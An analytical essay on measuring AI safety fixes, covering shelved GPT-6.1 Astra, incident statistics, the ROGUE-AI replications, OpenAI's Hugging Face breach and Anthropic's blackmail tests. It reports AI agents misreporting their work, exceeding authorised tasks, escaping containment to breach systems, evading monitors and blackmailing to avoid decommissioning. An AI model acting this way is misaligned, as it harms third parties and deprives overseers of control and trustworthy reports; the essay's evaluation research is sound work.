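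Pre-release tests can also contradict each other. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra worse than its predecessor in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

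Both results may be right, since ordinary coding tasks seldom offer an opportunity for such an attack, and the institute tested without OpenAI's usual safeguards. The institute also cautioned that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected its behaviour. Having released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can at least compare the first result with the model's behaviour in real use.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

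No such comparison is possible for the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) summarises the findings, which the Wall Street Journal first reported, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

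GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the original report did not name the evaluations. Whether deployment simulation played a part is not public. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. A more persistent agent may be more inclined to carry on without permission, and OpenAI had to weigh that risk against the improvement.

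Withholding the model was reasonable on this evidence, because a developer does not need a precise rate to decide that an agent which misreports its own actions shouldn't go to millions of people. But since the model was withheld, nobody will find out from users whether the tests understated the problem or exaggerated it, perhaps by setting up more temptations than ordinary work does.

How a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaves in real use will not show whether the warnings about GPT-6.1 were true, because it is a different model under different safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after establishing stronger safeguards. According to its system card, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting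 on its work.

### What a developer can still test on a withheld model

A developer that keeps an exact copy of the withheld version, with its system prompt, tools and graders, can still check parts of the forecast.

The test environment is the easiest part to check. Before releasing the new model, the developer can replay the current model on its own recent conversations and compare the flags with those from real use. This would expose a general fault, such as mismatched software, but it could miss a fault that matters only for the new model's habits. For example, if the current model rarely used the browser as a calculator, a badly simulated browser would hardly affect its results.

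The developer can also run the withheld model on new conversations as they arrive, without showing its replies to users. This shows whether the forecast stays accurate as the traffic changes. It can't show how users would have reacted to the replies, and the developer still has to simulate any tools.

Somebody has to work with the model to observe its real behaviour. A small group of staff could use the frozen version for coding in an isolated environment, with backups, no access to outside systems and a monitor that can stop the model. OpenAI already restricted internal use of its Astra models for an initial period before making them more widely available to staff as coding agents. Before the group starts, the developer should make a new forecast from the same staff's earlier tasks, because the forecast for ChatGPT's users covers different people and requests. If the new forecast proves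 accurate, the developer can put more trust in the simulation for this model, at least on this kind of work.

Such a trial can only check fairly common misbehaviour. In 5,000 supervised tasks, a rate of 40 per 100,000 produces two cases on average and a rate of 20 produces one, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two rates. With 50,000 tasks the averages are 20 and 10, and a cut-off at 15 cases would give the wrong answer about one time in ten. For the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a smaller trial might be enough if the model exceeds its instructions in several tasks out of a hundred. If it does so once in 100,000 tasks, staff would have to spend a very long time using a model the company considers unsafe before they learned anything.

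Outside evaluators with access to the frozen model could make their own forecast. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 openings from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An independent forecast can reveal a mistake in the developer's, but even if the two agree, both may be wrong in the same way, since neither uses data from real users of the new model.

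A developer can make the gap visible with very little effort by publishing every forecast it files, including those for models it later changes or withholds, and explaining why any went unchecked. In the invented example, a reader who knew that 45 of the 90 forecasts had gone unchecked, and that all 45 were above the release limit, would see that the checked forecasts were not a fair sample.

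## Judging whether a change made after an incident reduced the risk

A developer that changes a model after an incident and keeps it in use can compare the number of incidents before and after the change. The number often falls, but that alone is weak evidence that the change worked. The earlier number may have been unusually high by chance, people may detect or report incidents differently afterwards, users may give the model different tasks, and the developer may have changed something else around the same time.

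### Why the worst reading improves without a fix

Suppose an evaluator tests a coding agent for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Each produces 10 flags per sample on average, but the counts vary by chance. If the flags are independent, the highest of the 20 counts will be about 16. The developer picks that category and makes a change that has no effect. The next sample will have 10 flags in that category on average, a fall of nearly 40%.

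Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. It affects the readings taken after most fixes that follow an incident, because developers act when a reading is bad. A company that retrains its model after the worst month of the year would usually have had a better next month even without retraining.

In practice some categories really are worse than others, so only part of a high reading is chance. If nothing changes, the next reading will on average be roughly

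m + r(x − m)

where x is the high reading, m is the average across categories, and r is the share of the variation between categories that comes from true differences. In the example r is 0, so the expected next reading is 10. If r were 0.5, a category with 16 flags would have about 13 next time, and a useless fix would still seem to reduce flags by 19%.

The simplest protection is to test the unchanged model again before installing the fix. The second reading isn't biased, because the evaluator didn't use it to choose the category. She should then compare the fixed model's result with the second reading alone, because averaging the two readings would give 13 and keep half of the error.

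### Better detection can make a successful fix look like a failure

For example, a developer's agents might cause 40 unauthorised deletions in the quarter before a fix and 20 in the quarter after it. If the developer also improved its monitoring, so that it now detects 75% of deletions instead of 25%, reported deletions would rise from 10 to 15 even though the fix halved the actual number.

The opposite error, concluding that the risk fell when it did not, is more dangerous. Suppose agents make 40 deletions per quarter, and retraining teaches them to leave fewer traces, so the share detected falls from 75% to 25%. Reports would fall from 30 to 10 per quarter with no change in harm. Dividing the reports by the share detected gives the true number of deletions in both cases, but developers seldom know that share. They can estimate it by planting known cases in the logs or by having people read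 a random sample of the logs in full.

Delays in detection also make recent months look safer than they were. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of its newly disclosed incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month, and a developer finds half of them at once and the rest three months later. At the end of June, its records will show 20 incidents for each month up to March and 10 for each month since. A fix made on 1 April will seem to have halved the number of incidents. The developer can avoid this error by counting only the incidents it found within a set time after they happened, and using the same set time for every month.

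### What a count of public incidents measures

Outsiders have to rely on the number of incidents that become public, which also depends on who reports. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The number of published incidents would have risen that month even if its agents' behavior had not changed.

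*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 publicly reported incidents in which an agent's own action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used them more, and companies and journalists may have reported more of what went wrong.

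Most incident databases are voluntary. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) observe that these databases lack support from industry and government and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. A single entry can also cover several incidents. For example, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers several escapes in one AI-generated summary.

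Reporting laws don't yet solve this. Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or damage of more than a billion dollars. The fourth covers cases where a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

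Arnold and Llerena conclude that these laws arguably don't cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. European rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Even when a report is mandatory, the American state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

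Responding to an incident can change how often people report later ones. Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of a fine can deter people from reporting voluntarily to a regulator, so tougher penalties could reduce reports without reducing incidents. The US avoids this in aviation by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the voluntary reporting system.

It is also hard to infer causes from a public incident count. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. So an outsider who sees fewer incidents after a fix can't check whether the remaining ones were caused by the problem the developer says it fixed.

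### Changes in use and simultaneous updates

Customers who read about a deleted database may use their agents less. If incidents drop from 40 to 20 while the number of tasks drops from 100,000 to 50,000, the risk per task is the same as before.

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of tasks isn't enough if the mix of tasks also changes. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks, and 10% of them involve a live database. Those tasks lead to an incident 0.3% of the time and the others 0.01% of the time, which gives 39 incidents. If cautious customers halve the share of tasks that involve a live database, there will be about 25 incidents, a fall of 37% with the same agent and the same number of tasks.

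The type of task can affect the rate of harm more than the choice of model does. When Wang and colleagues tested five models on simulated copies of reported incidents, differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in the rate of harm, and differences between models explained 2%. The evaluator should therefore compare incident rates within each type of task.

When the developer makes several changes at the same time, their effects are harder to separate. If it retrains the agent, rewrites the system prompt and adds a filter in one week, any of the three may have caused a fall in incidents.

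### Building a better comparison

The first improvement is to take several readings before the change, because a single reading can't show whether incidents were already falling. In an invented example, an agent causes 40, 38, 36, 34, 32 and 30 incidents per 100,000 tasks in the six weeks before a fix, and 22, 20, 18 and 16 in the four weeks after it. The average falls from 35 to 19, but the rate was already falling by 2 a week before the fix.

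An interrupted time series takes this trend into account. It fits one line to the readings before the change and allows the line to shift or change its slope afterwards:

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂A(t) + β₃(t − t₀)A(t) + error

Y(t) is the incident rate in week t, and t₀ is the first week after the change. A(t) is 0 before the change and 1 from t₀ on. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the immediate shift, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Here the earlier trend predicts 28 incidents in week 7, and the agent caused 22, so β₂ is −6. The gap stays at 6 in the following weeks, so β₃ is 0.

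Next, the evaluator needs a comparison series that the fix did not affect, such as the same misbehaviour in another product. If that series fell 2 below its own trend in the same weeks, perhaps because customers had become more careful, the evaluator can credit the fix with only 4 of the drop of 6 in the original series.

| Comparison | Apparent effect per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Average before with average after | −16 |
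| Readings after the fix with the earlier trend | −6 |
| The same, allowing for the comparison series | −4 |

Both steps rest on assumptions. The straight line can't continue forever, since it would reach zero in week 21, and weekly counts fluctuate, so six readings give only a rough trend. If one very bad week prompted the fix, the evaluator should leave that week out of the trend, because regression to the mean would otherwise exaggerate the drop. The fix must also not affect the comparison series. If a restriction drives careless customers to the other product, incidents there will rise and the fix will look better than it is.

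Detection also has to stay constant. The developer can run the old monitor alongside the new one, using the new one for protection and the old one for the comparison. In the earlier example, the old monitor would flag 10 deletions and then 5. Although it misses three-quarters of them, it correctly shows that the number has halved, as long as it misses the same share in both periods. If the old monitor is no longer available but the developer kept the old logs, it can run the new monitor on them.

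An evaluator can run the old and new versions of the model on the same cases, which removes differences in use and detection. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 1,000 stored tasks, the new version fails 40, and 30 tasks are failed by both. Then 30 tasks fail only with the old version and 10 fail only with the new one. If the versions were equally risky, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Treating the 60 and 40 failures as if they came from two unrelated samples would give a probability of about 4%, so pairing the cases makes the evidence much stronger. The tasks should resemble real use and exclude any that the developer trained on to make the fix.

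### Rebuilding reported incidents with a matched control

Outsiders can rarely rerun the agent that caused an incident because they lack its logs and environment. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University instead built offline copies of reported incidents in which any model can be tested. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find reports, compare them with more detailed sources and build the copies. After a test, ordinary code inspects the files or accounts to check whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport what they did.

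In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database although the user had told it to change nothing. The report attributes the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. In the copy of this incident, an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes the live records. The matched control is the same except that the tests use a temporary database.

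For a model M, the effect of the reported cause is

τ(M) = P(harm | do(hazard)) − P(harm | do(no hazard))

where "do" means that the experimenter put the hazard in place or removed it. The difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of this effect if three conditions hold: some behaviour can trigger the harm when the hazard is present, no behaviour can trigger it when the hazard is absent, and the two versions differ only in the hazard. Two further conditions determine whether the result applies to the original incident. An agent doing its task normally must come across the hazard, and the copy must add no rule, pressure or hint that the report lacks. A copy that breaks these two can still give an accurate estimate, but of a different incident.

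The team used 253 reports to build 108 replications of 96 incidents. They ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on each version, usually three times. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the incident runs and in at most 1% of the control runs, so the hazards account for nearly all of the harm. Every incident run contains a hazard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

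Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications. That figure covers any replication in which at least one model, even an older one, caused harm at least once, including replications that the team later adjusted.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm by the five models, statistically significant difference from the control | 32 |
| Harm by the five models, weaker evidence | 23 |
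| Harm by the five models, no finished control | 2 |
| Harm only by older or weaker models | 23 |
| Harm only after adjustments to the replication | 16 |
| No harm | 12 |

The strongest evidence therefore covers 32 of the 108. Five of those 32 lack a control that differs only in the hazard, so something other than the hazard may explain part of the difference.

The team also tested a fix, using a method that developers could copy. They added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, and compared it with a neutral note of the same length. Because they used replications in which a model had already caused harm in at least two of three runs, regression to the mean could have lowered the harm rate even if the warning had no effect, but it would have done so under both notes. The harm rate stayed between 83% and 98% with the neutral note, but fell with the warning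 to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models.

A fix can also reduce harm by making the agent do less. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm, but GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a safeguard. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, although the two sets of tasks differed.

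### Auditing a newer model

Developers can rerun the replications on each new model. In the study, this cost between $0.54 and $47 per model. Wang and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only 63 of the 108 replications produced usable results. A setup error made 15 unusable, and Anthropic's safety filter made another 30 unusable by returning empty replies to the version that contained the hazard. More than half of the replications involve an attacker, so the filter was probably reacting to material that looked like a real attack.

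An empty reply doesn't show what the model would have decided. In the 63 remaining replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident runs, or roughly 23 of 190. Its overall rate would be about 8% if it would have caused no harm in the 30 replications that the filter removed, and about 40% if it would have caused harm in every run of those 30.

The right measure depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Empty replies count as harmless in estimating the risk to a customer who has the same filter, even though the agent leaves her task undone. To find out whether the model itself makes better decisions, the developer has to run it without the filter.

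The five earlier models caused harm in 15% to 35% of incident runs on the same 63 replications. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is 9% to 18%, so the model did clearly better than the worst of them but not clearly better than the best. It caused no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models did. In one of these, an agent tidying a user's files kept empty placeholders for documents stored in the cloud and deleted the originals.

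Each replication had three runs, so chance could explain some of these five improvements. A model that still caused harm half the time would have a one in eight chance of causing none in three runs. Zero harmful runs out of three is compatible with a true rate as high as 56%, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a rate as high as 11%.

If more runs confirm an improvement, there are at least three possible reasons for it. Models may have become more careful in general, the developer may have fixed this particular mistake, or the model may have read about the incident during training and learned to avoid that one situation. New tests can help to separate these explanations:

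| Reason for the improvement | Same hazard in an unfamiliar setting | Different hazards from unpublished incidents |
|---|---|---|
| General progress | Less harm | Less harm |
| Targeted fix | Less harm | No change |
| Familiarity with the published report | No change | No change |

General progress probably explains why current models don't repeat some incidents. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, reproduced 23 incidents that none of the five current models repeated, and these incidents involved products from different companies. A targeted fix is plausible for the placeholder deletion, because it happened in Anthropic's own product and a public bug report describes it.

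The evidence on familiarity is weaker. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. The five tested models caused harm in 7 of those 12 replications and in about half of the rest, so the recognisable incidents were no less likely to recur. But 12 is a small sample, and a model may have learned to avoid a mistake without being able to name the incident. The team has published its replications, so familiarity will be a more plausible explanation for later models' results.

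### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

A short follow-up can be misleading. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and compromised some of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to its technical report, OpenAI had rebuilt an overloaded internal service on 5 and 6 July, before the breach, which cut off the agents' unauthorised internet access and cleared a message board they had improvised. A check on 7 July would have suggested that the repair had worked, but by the end of 8 July the agents again had internet access and a message board.

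OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the later and much larger response. Monitors that read models' chain of thought had not covered the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. During the same period, it isolated its test environments more strictly, paused some training, and expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

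These changes push the number of detected incidents in different directions:

| Change | Effect on detected incidents | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring | Increase | Decrease if staff intervene in time |
| Stricter isolation | Decrease | Decrease |
| New alignment training | Decrease if it works | Decrease if it works |
| Pause in training | Decrease during the pause | Decrease during the pause |

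A rise in disclosed incidents would therefore not show that the response had failed. If incidents fell, it would still be unclear which part of the response had worked. So far, the absence of another breach on this scale is little evidence that the risk has fallen. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. If such a combination occurred once every two years on average, a developer that changed nothing would still have an 88% chance of going the next three months without one.

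There is some evidence that detection has improved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, its expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour, so the replay is a weak test of how well they would detect other kinds.

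An escape in September is better evidence, because OpenAI could not have prepared the monitors for it. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is a single case, however, and any escapes that the monitor missed would not be on record.

It is less clear whether the models themselves have become less likely to misbehave. OpenAI created a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during these evaluations. It found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Comparing two conditions on the same kind of test is a good design, but the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. They also measure the effect of the instructions and software, not of the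 new training.

OpenAI could use its old logs to judge whether the new training reduced the risk. It has already applied its latest monitors to past training runs and found that attempts to probe its infrastructure became more frequent during one of them. If it scored runs from before and after the new training with the same monitor, it would have several earlier measurements to compare against. The new models could still look safer than they are, because the monitor is best at recognising the old kind of misbehaviour.

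The tasks would also have to stay the same. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping them might be sensible, but it would reduce misbehaviour even if the model had not changed. Some research work has resumed under the new controls while other work still waits for upgrades, so it may be possible to compare the two. The comparison would help only if OpenAI did not use risk to decide which work to resume first.

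There is little outside evidence about the response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, but their investigation covers 26 June to 13 July, before the response began. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step of the incident, in which agents start using a shared board that nobody assigned to them. When the configuration listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents that could not finish their task posted requests on it. When the configuration listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents in the run posted. In another run, which had a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of the 50 agents that could not finish their task posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring,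 so its result can't be compared with the 11 of 35, but the rule alone was clearly not enough to stop agents from posting. This gives some support to OpenAI's decision to isolate its test environments instead of relying on instructions.

### The October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI reported that after its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% to 80% in production traffic (real conversations). The same report gives results from selected hard cases and from clinicians, and the three sets of figures measure different things.

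| Area | Fall in unsatisfactory replies, production traffic | Satisfactory replies on hard cases, before and after | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The first two sets compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o, so their smaller percentages don't contradict the others. The psychosis and mania figure from production also covers only "challenging" conversations. OpenAI credits the self-harm figure to additional safeguards as well as the improved model.

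The production estimates are the most relevant to users but the most sensitive to changes in detection. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 serious conversations, and 10% of the replies in them are unsatisfactory. If a broader detector adds 1,000 milder conversations, where only 2% of replies are unsatisfactory, the overall rate drops from 10% to 6% even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can strongly affect its numbers, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. It doesn't say whether it used the same detector and definitions for both periods.

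The hard cases avoid this problem because OpenAI ran both versions on the same ones. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the error rates on these cases "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours a new version whose weaknesses may lie elsewhere. Failures fell most on the two sets created for this update, by 90% for psychosis and mania and by 95% for emotional reliance. They fell by 47% and 44% on the two existing self-harm sets.

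The addendum also reports results for nine other categories of disallowed content, such as hate and personal data, which can serve as a comparison because the update wasn't mainly meant to improve them. Failures fell by 26% in the typical category and rose slightly for extremism. If that 26% reflects general progress between August and October, the targeted work reduced self-harm failures by only about a quarter beyond that. The true figure may be higher, since training on sensitive conversations could also have improved some of the other categories.

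All three sets of figures show improvement, so the replies probably did get better, but how much they improved in real use is much less certain. To measure this, OpenAI could use deployment simulation to have both versions reply to sensitive conversations from before the update, then have clinicians rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Clinicians in OpenAI's study agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so each reply would need several raters.

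## Measuring a model after the failed test has guided the fix

In OpenAI's October 2025 results, failures fell most on the two sets of hard cases that the company had created for that update. The update may have worked best where OpenAI tried hardest, but a model can also improve more on a test than it does in general. This is especially likely when a developer uses the same test to find a problem, guide the repair, and check whether the repair worked.

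For example, a coding agent might fail a test by deleting files from a folder called "production" without asking. The developer then trains it on similar tasks until it asks every time. The agent may have learned to ask before any risky deletion, or only before deleting from a folder with that name. It gets a perfect score either way, but a customer who keeps live files in a folder called "main" is safer only in the first case.

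### Goodhart's law

Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* traces this problem to the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, he observed that people who know how they are being assessed start to optimise the measure and neglect what it is supposed to track. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In an extreme case, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised when a car was in an emissions test and changed the engine's performance until the test was over.

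An AI developer can get a similar result without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not it reduces harm. Before the training, agents that asked permission in the test probably tended to ask elsewhere too, so the score helped distinguish careful agents from careless ones. Afterwards, every agent passes, so the score no longer distinguishes them.

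Many safety tests are easy to learn in this way. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that developers can run on any model. They found that 89% used a fixed set of data, 81% covered only risks that researchers had already defined, and 68% tested models only in isolated, single-turn exchanges. They classified the benchmarks by hand and treat these counts as indicative.

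Yu and colleagues also describe a chain of substitutions between a safety concept and a score. Researchers turn the concept into prompts, the model replies, and a grader turns the replies into a score. Each step can weaken the score's connection with harm, so halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm. A fix that targets the score can improve it at any of these steps without a matching reduction in harm.

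### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

How much a good score means depends on what the developer did with the test.

| Use of the test | What the developer does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusts the model until it passes | Little, unless a different test agrees |
| Choosing (validation) | Compares finished models and keeps one that passes | More, but less each time the results shape the next attempt |
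| Final check | Runs the test once, after choosing | As much as the test's accuracy allows |

A calculation that alignment researchers have debated shows how large the difference can be. In it, a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that reliably behaves as intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

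Out of 1,000 candidate models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass the test. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one using a different idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Alternatively, the developer could train each model until it passes. Many misaligned models may need a much smaller change to pass than to become aligned. If training makes only the smaller change every time, all 1,000 models pass but only 100 are aligned.

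A repair can also fall between these extremes. Suppose it makes half of the 810 failing misaligned models pass without curing them. Then 495 misaligned models pass alongside the 90 aligned ones, and a passing model has about a 15% chance of being aligned.

| What happens to models that fail | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
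| The developer discards them | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| A repair makes half of the misaligned ones pass, uncured | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Training makes all of them pass, uncured | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The last two rows assume that the repair cures no models, which the set-up doesn't establish. If a repair cured 200 of the failing misaligned models and made another 200 pass uncured, 290 of the 580 passing models would be aligned, which is 50% again. In this example, repairing models is at least as good as discarding them if the repair cures at least as many as it makes pass uncured. A developer can't tell from the test whether it does, because both groups pass.

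### Why rejecting failures may achieve less than 50%

The 50% figure depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently, but ideas from the same research community may well share a flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt then still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but the chance falls to 10% if the first pass comes on the second attempt and to about 1% if it comes on the third.

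Each failure makes it more likely that none of the fixes on the list works. Even if none does, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass, because one in ten misaligned models passes the test. Anyone judging the model that passed therefore needs to know how many failed before it.

The share of aligned candidates may also be much lower than 10%, and the test much less accurate. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several tests can help. If 1% of candidates are aligned, a model that passes two tests, each right 90% of the time, has a 45% chance of being aligned. This figure assumes that the tests make independent errors, so that a misaligned model that passes the first is no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second. Two tests by the same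 team, with similar scenarios and the same AI grader, are unlikely to meet that condition.

Reusing the same test creates another problem. In the calculation, every new candidate is a fresh draw from the list, so the developer learns nothing from earlier failures about how to pass. In practice, even a developer who never trains on the test reads the failed answers and designs the next attempt to avoid them. If this raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing model is aligned drops from 50% to 25%.

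### The case for training on some tests

Refusing to train on a test has a cost too. The example can be written in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

If 10% of models are aligned, and 90% of aligned models but only 10% of misaligned ones pass the test, a developer who discards the failures has a 50% chance of an aligned model after a pass. Training on the test makes the two pass rates more similar, so a pass is weaker evidence of alignment, but it may also increase the share of models that are aligned. If training raised that share from 10% to 60% and made every model pass, the test would no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but the developer would have a 60% chance of an aligned model instead of 50%.

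Defenders of this approach argue that training a model while it is still weak could shape the values it keeps, because it may have no way to pass the test except by behaving well. A more capable model with settled values may only learn how to pass. Cost also matters, because when only 18% of candidates pass, a developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes, which may be impossible if each requires a very large training run.

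They also suggest running good tests on cheap trial models to learn which ideas to abandon before the expensive run. This is usually a better use of a test than waiting to reject finished models, because it can improve the whole list of candidates. But training on some tests does damage. If a test penalises a model for admitting mistakes, training on it may favour models that conceal them.

Both sides can accept the odds formula but disagree about how often training on a test improves the model itself. This varies from test to test, and the developer needs a different test to find out whether the model has improved. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide misbehaviour from that monitor. A developer may therefore reasonably train on a test, but should then stop citing the score on that test as evidence that the model is safe.

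### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

Anthropic has compared training models on material similar to a test they failed with training them on quite different material. The test came from a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which models acting as agents faced fictional dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, a model reads company emails and learns that it is about to be decommissioned and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. It can then threaten to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 having the highest rate.

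Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the repair at greater length in *Teaching Claude Why*. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the test, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the model declined. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

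| Training material | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines and explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last set is much less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma and has to act. Kutasov and colleagues report that the model trained on this set did better overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the three tests but did not reduce misalignment on their held-out assessment. An evaluator who saw only those three tests would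 have rated the two repairs as equally good.

Training on material unlike the test was not enough by itself. Claude had rewritten the advice in that material to fit the principles Anthropic sets out for it, and without this rewriting misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal in both kinds of training material.

The same pattern appeared in released models. Kutasov and colleagues state that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only production models trained on the similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

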